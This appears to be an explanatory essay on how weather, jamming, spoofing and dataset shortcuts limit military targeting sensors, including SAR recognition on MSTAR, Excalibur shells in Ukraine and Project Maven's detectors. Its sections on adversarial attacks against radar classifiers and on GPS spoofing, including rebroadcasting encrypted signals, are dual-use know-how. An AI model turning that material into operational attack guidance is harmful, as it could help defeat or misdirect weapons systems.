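No software can restore contrast that the camera did not record. For example, a camera might record 256 levels of brightness, and a vehicle might differ from the ground by 50 levels in clear air. When visibility is 1 km, that difference shrinks to 7 levels at 500 m, one level at 1 km and about a seventh of a level at 1.5 km. At 500 m, software can stretch the 7 levels back to 50, but it magnifies the noise by the same factor. At 1.5 km, the camera will usually round the vehicle and the ground to the same number. The image is then the same whether or not the vehicle is there, so software cannot use it to detect the vehicle.

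In practice, a camera can detect a vehicle a little beyond the cut-off, because averaging frames reduces the noise that varies randomly between them. Averaging 100 frames of a still scene, which takes just over three seconds at 30 frames a second, cuts the noise tenfold and adds about 590 m of range in this fog. The next 590 m would take 10,000 frames, or more than five minutes, and the vehicle would have to stay still throughout.

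A learned restoration model can produce a sharp picture even when the signal is lost, because it fills the gap with whatever its training images make likely. If most of those images contained vehicles, it may draw a vehicle whether or not one was there. The restored picture would be less reliable evidence than the foggy original, even though it would look better.

### Flying closer

Moving the sensor closer recovers information because more of the target's light reaches it and the target covers more pixels. In fog with 1 km visibility, moving from 1 km to 500 m raises the remaining contrast from 2% to 14%, and moving to 250 m raises it to 38%. However, detecting the target at closer range leaves less time to act. A munition flying at 250 metres a second that first detects its target at 500 m has two seconds to identify it and steer.

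Flying lower gives a pilot a clearer view of the target but is more dangerous. Over Kosovo, NATO kept most aircraft above 15,000 feet, out of reach of guns and shoulder-fired missiles. The threat of missiles therefore made bombing harder even when none hit an aircraft. Looking down at 30 degrees, a pilot at 15,000 feet is about 9 km from the target, compared with 3 km at 5,000 feet. In even haze with 10 km visibility, about 3% of the target's contrast would remain from the higher altitude and 30% from the lower. Real haze usually thins with height, so the difference would be smaller.

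On 14 April American pilots attacked a refugee convoy near Djakovica, partly because they seem to have misidentified the vehicles by eye. Seventy-three civilians died. NATO then let the airborne controllers who identified targets over Kosovo descend to 5,000 feet when necessary.

An uncrewed aircraft can fly lower without risking a pilot, but light drones often perform badly in the weather that makes a closer look necessary. Ice sometimes kept American Predator drones from working properly over the Balkans in 1999. In September 2002 a Predator over southwestern Asia flew into a cloud, lost contact with its controller and crashed.

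## Radar: seeing through cloud, and being deceived

Radar works through the kind of cloud that hid targets over Kosovo, and it works equally well at night because it transmits its own radio waves. Many airborne radars that image the ground operate in the X-band, at a frequency near 10 gigahertz and a wavelength of about 3 centimetres. Cloud barely affects these waves, just as it barely affected the satellite signals that guided JDAMs.

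Longer waves produce a blurrier picture. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With 3-centimetre waves and an antenna one metre wide, the beam is about 150 metres across 5 kilometres away. Such a radar can measure the distance to a tank but cannot show its shape.

### Building an image from a moving antenna

Synthetic aperture radar uses the movement of its aircraft to get a sharper picture. As the aircraft flies past the scene, the radar sends out hundreds of pulses a second and records each echo, including where the wave was in its cycle when it arrived. The aircraft's distance to each spot on the ground changes in a slightly different way. For every spot in turn, a computer shifts the recorded echoes to correct for that spot's changing distance, then adds them up. Echoes from that spot reinforce one another, while echoes from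 elsewhere fall out of step and mostly cancel.

The result is about as sharp as if the aircraft had carried an antenna as long as its flight path. To separate points a distance ρ apart at range R, with wavelength λ, the path has to be about

L = λR / 2ρ

long. For 0.3-metre detail at 5 kilometres, that is 250 metres. Detail in the other direction, away from the aircraft, comes from timing the echoes, and it improves as the pulse covers a wider band of frequencies. A band of 600 megahertz separates points about 25 centimetres apart. The calculation assumes that the scene stands still, so a moving vehicle appears smeared or in the wrong place.

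A radar image resembles a grainy black-and-white photograph, but its brightness has little to do with how a vehicle looks. A flat plate tilted away from the radar reflects the pulse elsewhere and appears dark, while a corner where plates meet sends the pulse straight back and appears very bright. Turning the vehicle slightly can rearrange the bright points. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only people with training and experience can pick out the subtle differences between such images, which is one reason to use software.

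### Rain and clutter

Radar works in most weather, but Danklmayer, in *Precipitation Effects for X- and Ka-band SAR*, argues that it can't be called an all-weather sensor above 3 gigahertz, a range that includes X-band. Heavy rain and hail reflect part of the pulse, which leaves a white patch in the image, and weaken the part that passes through, which leaves a dark one. Danklmayer, Döring and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of Atmospheric Propagation Effects in SAR Images*, investigated such patches in the first image from the German satellite TerraSAR-X. Thin cloud and light rain do little or no harm, and in Europe rain affects far less than a tenth of the data. The simplest remedy is to take the image again once the rain has moved on, which a missile in flight can't do.

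Rain can also be a bigger problem for a missile's radar, because the nose has room for only a small antenna. Designers can keep the beam narrow by shortening the wavelength, but rain absorbs and scatters short waves more. *Performance Limits for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Doerry, 2006) lists the losses for an aircraft's radar in heavy rain of 16 millimetres an hour. At 94 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 3 millimetres, a radar flying low loses 23 decibels for each kilometre of range, counting the trip out and back. That leaves 0.5% of the echo's power at one kilometre and about 0.0025% at two.

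The ground and what stands on it often cause radar more trouble than rain does. Short grass produces weak, even clutter (unwanted echoes), so a tank stands out against it. Buildings and trees are harder because they cast radar shadows that can hide a vehicle. The top of a tall tree may also be nearer to the aircraft than its base, so its echo arrives first and the image shows the tree lying across the ground in front of it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared images of one car taken at the same angle in different places. The car's appearance changed markedly, as shadows at a factory weakened its echo and trees in woodland added their own echoes.

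### Chaff, noise and false echoes

An opponent can add unwanted signals on purpose. Chaff is a cloud of thin metal-coated strips or fibres that an aircraft or ship releases as a decoy. Each strip reflects a little of the radar pulse, and together they can reflect more strongly than the real target or fill a stretch of sky with echoes. British bombers first dropped it in a major raid over Hamburg in July 1943. Like a flare, chaff slows down almost at once while the aircraft flies on, so a radar that measures speed can ignore whatever is drifting with the wind. This helps less when the target is a slow ship.

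A noise jammer transmits a strong random signal on the radar's frequency. If the target carries the jammer, the jamming has to travel only one way, while the radar's pulse has to go out and back. Radio waves weaken with the square of the distance on each trip, so at range R the jamming is proportional to 1/R² and the echo to 1/R⁴:

echo ÷ jamming ∝ (1/R⁴) ÷ (1/R²) = 1/R²

Halving the range makes the jamming four times as strong but the echo sixteen times as strong, so the ratio of echo to jamming improves fourfold. In an invented example, if the jamming is 100 times as strong as the echo at 40 kilometres, the two are equal at 4 kilometres, and the echo is stronger at closer range. A noise jammer also reveals its own direction, and some missiles can steer towards the jammer.

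Synthetic aperture radar gains less than ordinary radar does by moving closer to its target. Doerry shows that the strength of its image relative to the receiver's own noise falls with the cube of the range instead of the fourth power. This is because the aircraft has to fly a longer path from farther away to get the same detail, so it adds up more echoes. By the same reasoning, halving the range to a jammer on the target would only double the strength of the image relative to the jamming.

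A jammer can spoof a radar with false echoes by recording its pulse and sending back delayed copies. Each millionth of a second of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent range, and several copies can look like several targets. Changing the pulse from one transmission to the next helps the radar reject old copies, but a jammer that returns each pulse quickly enough can still deceive it. A second kind of sensor is a stronger check, as it is against other spoofing.

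### MSTAR: ten vehicles on grassland

Radar recognition software can do well in a test for the wrong reasons, even when no opponent is interfering. The best-known test uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection of radar images that two US military research agencies produced in the 1990s. The public part shows ten types of vehicle on flat grassland, mostly Soviet designs such as the T-72 tank. Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of all studies of automatic target recognition with synthetic aperture radar still rely on MSTAR.

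In the standard test, researchers train a model on radar images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Learned classifiers now get about 99% right. But as Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS*, all the images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles, so the test images show the same ground as the training images.

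Researchers have known since 2004 that this inflates the scores. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect with a modern network by blanking out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, to leave only a border of ground 16 pixels wide. After training on these borders, the network still chose the right vehicle type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The published details of the collection do not explain why each vehicle's surroundings are so distinctive. Vegetation may contribute, since *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) notes that its height, density and water content affect the echo even on flat grassland.

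The borders show that a network could use the ground, but not that an ordinary classifier does. When Shaya trained the network on the vehicle with most of its surroundings removed, it scored 98.5%, so the vehicle alone contains almost all the information needed. In an earlier experiment that Shaya describes, Belloni and colleagues trained a classifier on complete images and removed the ground only at the test stage. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, nearly as low as the 27% it reached when they removed the vehicle instead. Some of the drop may be because the training images had no blanked-out areas, but a classifier that had learned to use only the vehicle should have lost much less accuracy.

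### New places and new angles

Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR dataset as a harder replacement for MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings, at four angles. When the training and test images came from the same mixture of conditions, the best network scored 96.4%. The team then trained ten networks on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them on images from a city, a factory and woodland. The best scored 33.6%, and in woodland seven of the ten scored below 7%. Bad weather is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the team collected most of the data when there was no rain or snow.

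Shaya repeated the test and found that the background now did harm. The network scored 96.8% on new images from the training settings but only 22.8% in the new ones. Removing most of the background raised the second figure to 30.8%. That recovered only a small part of the loss, so the background shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. Shadows and overlapping echoes also change the image of the vehicle itself. (Shaya's cropped images still contained some ground around most vehicles, so the background's true share of the loss may be larger.)

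Training on more radar images did not remove the shortcut. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds, scored 79.2% on the MSTAR borders, higher than Shaya's first network. It scored the same 99.1% on complete images, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

Changing the viewing angle can lower scores as much as changing the place. Liu and colleagues trained networks on images taken at a downward angle of 15 degrees. The best score was 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 and 21.3% at 60. Changing the radar frequency band lowered scores far less, with a best score of 89.2%. Shaya found a similar decline with angle while keeping the number of training images fixed. Spreading those images over more angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer images.

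An army will have pictures of some vehicles from many angles and of others from only a few. Shaya imitated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, the network recognised those ten types just 9.0% of the time. When Shaya trained it without any images at 60 degrees, the figure was 22.4%, so adding pictures of some vehicles at that angle made recognition of the others worse. With those pictures added, the network mistook 89.5% of the 60-degree images of the ten types for one of the other 30. If the 30 were enemy vehicles and the ten were civilian ones, these errors would be false alarms.

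Shaya suggests a remedy that does not need a better network. The radar's viewing angle is known, so the software can check whether it has reference images of each candidate vehicle from near that angle and, if not, pass the decision to an analyst. A munition that has lost its radio link cannot reach an analyst, so it would have to break off the attack.

### Attacks on radar recognition

No one was trying to cause these errors. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a defence, argues that deliberate changes to radar images are especially dangerous because the images are noisy and low in contrast, making classifiers more sensitive to small alterations than they are with ordinary photographs.

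Some attacks alter only the stored image. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly warped MSTAR images, allowing more distortion in the background than in the vehicle. They tested eight networks, each at least 96% accurate on normal images. On average, the warping made a network misclassify 78.6% of the images it had previously classified correctly. For one network the figure was 81.7%, and training it on attacked images reduced this only to 63.0%.

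In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) darkened part of each ship's echo in 100 images to fool a ship detector, YOLOv5. The detector missed 4% of the ships before the change and 41% after it. False alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image. The title calls the attack physically realizable because a jammer might produce a similar effect, but the team changed only image files.

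Lemeire and colleagues came closer to a real attack by modelling the radar's signal. They simulated small corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that send a pulse straight back, on and around the vehicles in MSTAR. The simulated attacker knew the design of the radar and the recognition network but not the direction the radar would look from. Four reflectors caused a network with 99.6% accuracy to misclassify 69.1% of the images it had previously got right, and eight raised this to 82.2%. Four reflectors placed at random caused it to misclassify only 7.4%, so adding bright spots was not enough without careful placement. To choose the positions, an attacker would need to know a good deal about the network, or about one that makes similar mistakes.

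Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulated a transmitter that adds a carefully shaped signal to a vehicle's radar echo in *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. The signal fooled six networks about 91% of the time on average. Signals tuned against one network also fooled others up to 75.6% of the time.

Nobody built or measured a physical device in any of these four studies. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on synthetic aperture radar, although a military test might well stay secret. In the field, the reflectors would stand on uneven ground and the attacker might know little about the opponent's software. The success rates may also partly reflect the weaknesses of MSTAR, since a network that has learned to rely on the grass is easier to mislead by changing the grass. A better-trained classifier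 might resist. But an attacker who only wants to confuse the radar does not need to exploit a particular network, because reflectors, chaff and noise can produce false targets or hide real ones.

### How much all-weather sensing solves

Radar solves much of the problem of cloud, at least for targets that stay still. It is most useful against a bridge or a runway, because the software can compare the new image with an older one of the same place. Over Kosovo, it could have shown vehicles in the open on many days when cameras showed only cloud, but deciding which were military would still have been difficult. The scores of 20% to 35% in new settings are probably too low for that task, because telling a tank from a tractor is easier than telling 40 civilian vehicle models apart. The 99% on MSTAR is certainly too high, because each type of vehicle in that dataset was imaged on its own patch of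 grass, which would not be the case on a battlefield.

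## Satellite-guided shells under jamming: Excalibur in Ukraine

The Excalibur artillery shell also did far better in tests than on the battlefield. The American 155-millimetre shell steers itself to a set of coordinates using GPS and an inertial unit. In January and February 2014, the US Army fired the Excalibur 1b, then a new version, at a proving ground in Arizona. The shells were 97% reliable, against a requirement of 90%, according to *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, an assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests.

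The Army jammed GPS in some of these tests. DOT&E reports that Excalibur met its 10-metre accuracy requirement with or without jamming. At a range of 32 kilometres without jamming, half the shells landed within 3.7 metres of the aim point, and across all the firings half landed within 2 metres. The assessment does not give the number of shells or the strength of the jamming, so it is weak evidence of how Excalibur would perform against an army with powerful jammers.

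### The record in Ukraine

Most of what is public about Excalibur in Ukraine comes from confidential Ukrainian assessments that the Washington Post and the New York Times described in May 2024. According to Kyiv Post, which summarised both newspapers' reports, the assessments cover nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired from American M777 howitzers between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August. The Washington Post's article, republished in the Sun Journal, reports a similar fall, from over 50% to under 10%, and says the Ukrainians blamed Russian jamming. Valerii Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, also publicly blamed jamming, according to EurAsian Times' *Touted As ‘Biggest Threat’ To Russian Military, Moscow’s EW Manages To Deflate*. In August 2023, the US Army ordered another $276.5 million worth of Excalibur shells,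 according to Hoffman (2023), in *Raytheon awarded 276M to supply Army GPS guided artillery shells*.

The 97% reliability rate is compatible with the 6% hit rate because reliability here presumably means that the electronics survived firing, the fins opened and the warhead went off. A shell can do all of that and still miss because its computer had the wrong position. If 97% of the shells fired in Ukraine also worked, breakdowns caused about 3 misses per 100 shots, out of a total of 45 in January and 94 in August.

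The 6% figure is much less certain than it looks. The Ukrainian assessment relied on people seeing where shells landed, and it cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many of those landed unobserved. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* describes the percentages as confirmed strikes. If a crew fires 100 shells, 20 hit, and a drone watches only 30 of the 100, the drone will confirm about six hits. Dividing by all 100 shells gives 6%, although the true rate is 20%. Dividing by the 30 observed shells gives 20%, but an estimate based on six hits could easily be well off. The newspapers do not explain which method the Ukrainians used. The decline is still much better established than its size, because even 20% would be a steep fall from 55%.

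The reported costs do not quite match the hit rates either. The cost of each successful strike rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million. At a constant price per shell, a fall in the hit rate from 55% to 6% would have raised it about ninefold.

Jamming may not explain every miss. Kyiv Post points out that crews could have entered the wrong position or height for the target, or skipped some of the laborious programming. It also notes that the newspapers do not report how close a shell had to land to count as a hit. Crew mistakes would have lowered the hit rate in January too, so they explain the decline only if they became more common. A bigger problem for the jamming explanation is that guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS. Nobody has publicly explained why. Jamming may also have affected the drones that located the targets,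 so that crews received bad coordinates whatever shell they were firing. That would be a common-cause failure, which a better receiver in the shell would not fix.

### The figure given to Congress

Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute in Washington, gave a different figure in *Too Critical to Fail* (Patt, 2024), his written testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024. He wrote that Excalibur's success rate was initially 70% and fell to 6% after six weeks. He credited the figures to Jack Watling, a specialist in land warfare at RUSI, a British defence institute.

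Patt's starting figure of 70% and the Ukrainian 55% can both be right, because his refers to Excalibur's first use in Ukraine, in 2022, while the Ukrainian percentages start in January 2023. His six weeks is harder to reconcile with a fall between January and August. Defense One's *Today’s battles happen at the pace of software* (2024) quotes him telling the same hearing that the drop took "a matter of a few months". Patt also wrote that a Ukrainian radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming, but told the hearing three weeks, so his timings deserve little weight.

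Excalibur's performance could have collapsed quickly in one place but slowly overall, since the jammers presumably did not arrive everywhere at once. An artillery commander in the Donetsk region told the New York Times that his unit had given up on Excalibur in early 2023, around the time that the average across the fronts was 55%. Both accounts end at 6%, but they may have drawn on the same Ukrainian data, so one may not independently confirm the other.

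### Why the signal is easy to drown

A GPS receiver works out its distance from each satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light, c. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which throws off every distance by the same amount:

c × (arrival time − sending time) = true distance + c × clock error

A clock error of one millionth of a second in the receiver adds 300 metres to the measured distance to each satellite. The receiver therefore needs a fourth satellite to solve for the clock error as well as its three coordinates.

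The satellite signals are very weak when they arrive. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* gives a strength equivalent to about a fifth of a quadrillionth of a watt, and an American test engineer quoted by MilitarySpot put it at "much less than a quadrillionth". A receiver can detect them only by matching them against a known pattern and adding up many repetitions.

RUSI compares this with the R-330Zh, a Russian jammer with a reported power of 10 kilowatts. At 30 kilometres, its signal would be roughly 13 to 25 million times as strong as the one from space. Distance accounts for a factor of about 450,000, because the satellite is about 670 times as far away as the jammer and radio waves weaken with the square of the distance. A good receiver can tolerate interference thousands of times stronger than the satellite signal, but not millions of times. The calculation assumes a clear path from the jammer and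 a receiver with no special protection. Hills often block the jammer's signal from reaching soldiers on the ground, but they don't shield a shell high in its arc.

Jamming this powerful reveals the transmitter's position, and Ukrainian forces have sometimes sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing satellite-guided rockets. It can also disrupt Russia's own satellite navigation, because Russia's GLONASS satellites transmit some signals similar to those of GPS.

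### Spoofing: a helicopter in New Mexico and a drone in Iran

Spoofing, unlike jamming, gives a weapon no cue to switch to inertial navigation, because the receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal. Published accounts do not establish which method Russia used against Excalibur, and Kyiv Post considers both possible.

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas showed that spoofing could take control of a drone's flight. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them to White Sands, New Mexico, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes how the team sent false signals from half a mile away to a small helicopter drone, making its receiver calculate that the drone was rising straight up. The autopilot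 responded by descending. AIN's *US investigating spoofing* (2012) reports that a manual override stopped the descent 10 feet above the ground.

The researchers imitated civil GPS signals, which are unencrypted and have a published format. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the target as an "unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". The test showed that spoofing can steer an aircraft that relies on civil GPS, but not that it would work on a military receiver. Humphreys said in The Daily Texan's *UT professor’s UAV hacking brings him before Congress* (2012) that simple techniques could make spoofing much harder, though none was foolproof.

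The experiment was partly a response to Iran's capture of an RQ-170, a secret American surveillance drone operated by the CIA, six months earlier in December 2011. The drone had only minor damage to its undercarriage, and Iran claimed to have brought it down by spoofing. Neither the CIA nor the Pentagon has explained the loss, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*.

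The drone's good condition suggests a fairly gentle landing, which fits both the Iranian account and a fault after which the drone's own software brought it down. Humphreys's experiment made the Iranian claim more plausible, but supports it directly only if the RQ-170 was using civil signals. A military drone would normally use encrypted signals, although jamming might have forced it back to civil ones if its designers had allowed that. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the drone's flight records.

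### How far a weapon drifts without satellites

Inertial navigation adds up acceleration twice, first to get speed and then to get position, so the effect of a small constant error grows with the square of time:

position error = ½at²

An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after a minute. In a steady glide, a sensor tilted by only a thousandth of a radian, or about 0.06 degrees, causes an error of that size because it registers part of the upward force on the weapon as sideways acceleration.

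According to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, a 155 mm shell takes 75 seconds to reach a target 25 kilometres away. An error in the shell's inertial unit that would put it 28 metres off target if it had no satellite signal for the whole flight would put it only 2 metres off if it lost the signal for the last 20 seconds. This could explain how Excalibur passed its jamming tests and later failed in Ukraine. An inertial unit that has just had a good satellite fix can guide the shell through a short gap, but Russian jammers along a front may cover most of the flight. The shell then never gets a good fix to start from, and an error of 1 metre a second in its estimated starting speed adds 75 metres to the miss.

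The Pentagon does not publish Excalibur's accuracy without GPS, but it does for JDAM, the satellite-guided bomb that NATO used through cloud over Kosovo. The U.S. Air Force gives a circular error probable, the radius within which half the bombs land, of 5 metres with GPS and 30 metres without. (An older fact sheet, Minot Air Force Base's *Joint Direct Attack Munitions GBU 31/32/38*, gives 13 metres with GPS and the same 30 without.) Thirty metres sounds like a modest loss, but it matters a great deal against a small target. If the misses scatter evenly around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped way, the chance of landing within a distance r is

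P = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

where CEP is the circular error probable. Suppose a weapon has to land within 10 metres to destroy a gun. With a CEP of 5 metres it succeeds 94% of the time, and with a CEP of 30 metres only 7%. A weapon can therefore go from nearly always hitting to nearly always missing while its inertial fallback works exactly as designed. The resemblance to Excalibur's 6% may be a coincidence, since the shell's own figures are secret.

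The 30-metre figure also applies only to flights of up to 100 seconds, and only if the aircraft passes the bomb an accurate position and speed before release. If a single constant acceleration error caused the whole 30-metre miss, that error would be 0.006 m/s². Ukraine received an extended-range JDAM that can glide 80 kilometres. At an assumed 250 metres a second, the longest glide would last 320 seconds, and the same acceleration error would cause a miss of about 300 metres.

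JDAMs in Ukraine missed by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres in the weeks after Russia discovered that it could jam them. Ordinary drift within the published limits cannot explain the larger misses. Long glides, poor starting data from Ukraine's Soviet-designed aircraft or spoofing could explain them.

Ukraine's other satellite-guided weapons had mixed results. JDAM bombs had a hit rate above 60% for much of 2023. The manufacturer supplied more jam-resistant guidance in May, but Russia stepped up its countermeasures and the rate reached a low in July. Nearly 90% of GBU-39s, smaller bombs that Ukraine received in November 2023, hit their targets. A ground-launched version did badly because of jamming and other problems. Not every GPS-guided weapon failed as Excalibur did, although Ukrainian officials expected those that still worked in 2024 to lose their effectiveness within a year.

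### Encrypted signals

Encryption is mainly a defence against spoofing. The newest American military signal, M-code, follows a secret pattern, so an opponent cannot create a convincing copy from scratch. A receiver that accepts only M-code would have ignored signals like those Humphreys sent. Encryption does much less against jamming, because the receiver still has to detect the real signal. An electronic warfare expert told RUSI that a powerful enough jammer can prevent this.

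The same expert described how to spoof an encrypted signal without breaking the code, by receiving the real signal and rebroadcasting it more strongly. The secret pattern is still correct, but the signal arrives late because it has taken a longer route, and each ten-millionth of a second of delay adds 30 metres to the distance the receiver measures. RUSI treats the use of this method against JDAM as hypothetical.

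American forces were still introducing M-code in 2026. HigherGov's *Precision Artillery Munitions*, a summary of the Army's 2026 budget request, lists work to fit M-code receivers to Excalibur. The Army planned to award the next production contract in April 2026 and expected the first shells a year later. The Air Force office AFLCMC has paid companies to design a more resistant M-code receiver for aircraft and ships, but that work is still at the concept stage. Janes reports an order for about 80,000 M-code antennas for a kit that adds guidance to ordinary shells.

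Encryption creates a new weakness because the weapon needs secret keys that somebody has to load. According to Kyiv Post, it is unclear whether Ukraine's MiG-29 and Su-27 aircraft could pass the encrypted GPS capability to a bomb. An army that gives such weapons to an ally must also share the keys or supply a less protected version.

### Antennas that reject interference

A receiver with several small antennas can work out the direction a jamming signal is coming from, because the signal reaches each antenna at a slightly different moment. The receiver can then shift and combine the antennas' outputs to cancel the jamming. This blocks almost all signals from that direction, but the receiver can still pick up satellites elsewhere in the sky. If ten satellites are in view and three are in the blocked direction, seven remain, and the receiver needs only four.

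The method is well established. *MALD-J navigation system flight test demonstrates performance in GPS jamming environment* (Iriarte, 2017) reports six test flights of an air-launched decoy with an antenna of this type. The method works best on larger weapons because the antennas normally sit about half a wavelength apart, or about 10 centimetres for GPS, and a shell is only 15.5 centimetres across. Designers can place them closer together, but this usually reduces performance. In 2026, one of AFLCMC's aims for its new receiver was still to reduce size, weight and power consumption.

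An opponent can respond by using more jammers. With simple processing, an array of four antennas can independently cancel signals from at most three directions, and each blocked direction may hide more satellites from the receiver. RUSI suggests that Russia could therefore place several jammers around a valuable target. The jammers need not all be powerful, because they are close to where the weapon will land.

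### Matching the ground to a stored map

A weapon can also find its position by comparing a camera image of the ground below with a stored aerial image. A computer slides the camera image across the stored one and scores how well they match at each position. One common score is a correlation, which is close to 1 when the light and dark areas line up and close to 0 when the images are unrelated. The position with the highest score becomes the weapon's new fix, and the inertial navigation error starts to build again from there.

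Inertial navigation makes the search manageable. If the weapon has drifted by no more than 20 metres in any direction and each pixel covers one metre, the computer has to try about 1,600 positions. After 300 metres of drift it has to try about 360,000, and there is a greater risk that some other field will look like the right one. (Target lock uses similar image comparisons, but it follows a chosen object and does not need a map.)

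Other systems compare the height of the ground with a stored height map. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, was less susceptible to jamming because it navigates this way as well as by GPS. Russian air defences still shot down some of the missiles.

Jamming cannot block a camera's view of the ground, but cloud, fog and smoke can. Snow, a harvest or heavy shelling can also make the stored image out of date, and open sea or a uniform plain may offer nothing to match. A learned matching program may tolerate some of these changes better than simple correlation, but it is exposed to distribution shift, where scenes differ from its training data. A false match, like spoofing, gives the weapon a precise but incorrect position. The computer can reject a fix that is much farther from the inertial estimate than drift could explain, such as a sudden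 jump of 400 metres when drift cannot have exceeded 50. The same check catches spoofing that shifts the position abruptly, but not a false signal that moves it slowly enough to look like drift.

A camera is harder to use in a shell than in a cruise missile, because it must survive being fired from a gun and has very little time to work. If a shell covers 25 kilometres in 75 seconds, a steep fall at its average speed from a cloud base at 1,000 metres lasts about three seconds. In that time the shell must take a picture, find the match and steer.

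The US Army now requires its next long-range shell to have a mode that works without GPS. Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round* reports that one candidate hit targets more than 74 miles away in a 2025 test, and that the Army wants the shell in initial service by fiscal year 2030. Image matching is one way to meet this requirement, and another is to have the shell find the target with its own seeker. In June 2026 General Dynamics announced a contract for a competing design that uses a seeker, according to EDR Magazine's *GDOTS Awarded 155mm Extended Range Artillery Projectile Contract* (2026). The design is based on an existing shell that can hit moving and stationary targets. A shell with a seeker can tolerate a navigation error of tens of metres if the target is still in the seeker's view when the shell arrives. But unlike a shell that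 flies to coordinates, it has to tell the target from decoys and civilian vehicles.

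## Project Maven's object detectors in snow and jungle

The image software in Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, also has to tell military vehicles from everything else in a picture. The project began in April 2017, when American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem where no lives were at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. Marking objects in video seemed to fit. But *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, reports that Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who ran the project, had always intended to use it for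 targeting.

### Detectors, platform and language models

Maven is now the name for several kinds of software. Its object detectors are machine-learning models that mark vehicles, people and ships in drone and satellite images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses such images for the US government, took over the detectors in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

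Maven Smart System is a data platform built mainly by Palantir. It shows the detections on a map with intercepted signals and other data, from about 179 feeds in all, and helps staff choose a weapon and get an attack approved. The military later added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Manson told Bateman that these models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in images.

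Two figures reported for the platform measure how quickly an army can get from an image to an attack. People sometimes cite this speed as evidence that the detectors are accurate, but neither figure shows how often the software identifies objects correctly. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the platform to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

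### The published results

The detectors were first used in Somalia in late 2017, and their boxes flickered on and off the screen. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software judged each frame of video separately. If a detector found a person in a hypothetical 70% of frames, at 30 frames a second, the box would be missing from about nine frames every second. Analysts found the flicker distracting and soon stopped using the software.

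Project Maven's software labelled clouds as flying school buses in 2017, and in Afghanistan the next year it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Public accounts at the time were more favourable. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim of about 80% accuracy one week into combat trials.

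The detectors improved over desert, then failed in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, and again in Ukraine in early 2022. Manson told The Wire China in June 2026 that the detectors could not recognise objects in snow or deal with tanks that had lost their turrets.

In February 2024, Bloomberg published the only known comparison of Maven's object detectors with human analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, gives the results for objects in general. Nordot gives the same percentages for tanks and adds a figure for snow.

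| When | Where | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | First combat trials | About 80% accuracy | Trajectory Magazine |
| 2017–18 | Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Before 2022 | Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Before 2022 | Philippines | 30% success or lower | The Wire China |
| Early 2022 | Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
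| After 2022, exact year unknown | Ukraine | Ten wrong detections per km² | *Point, click, destroy* |
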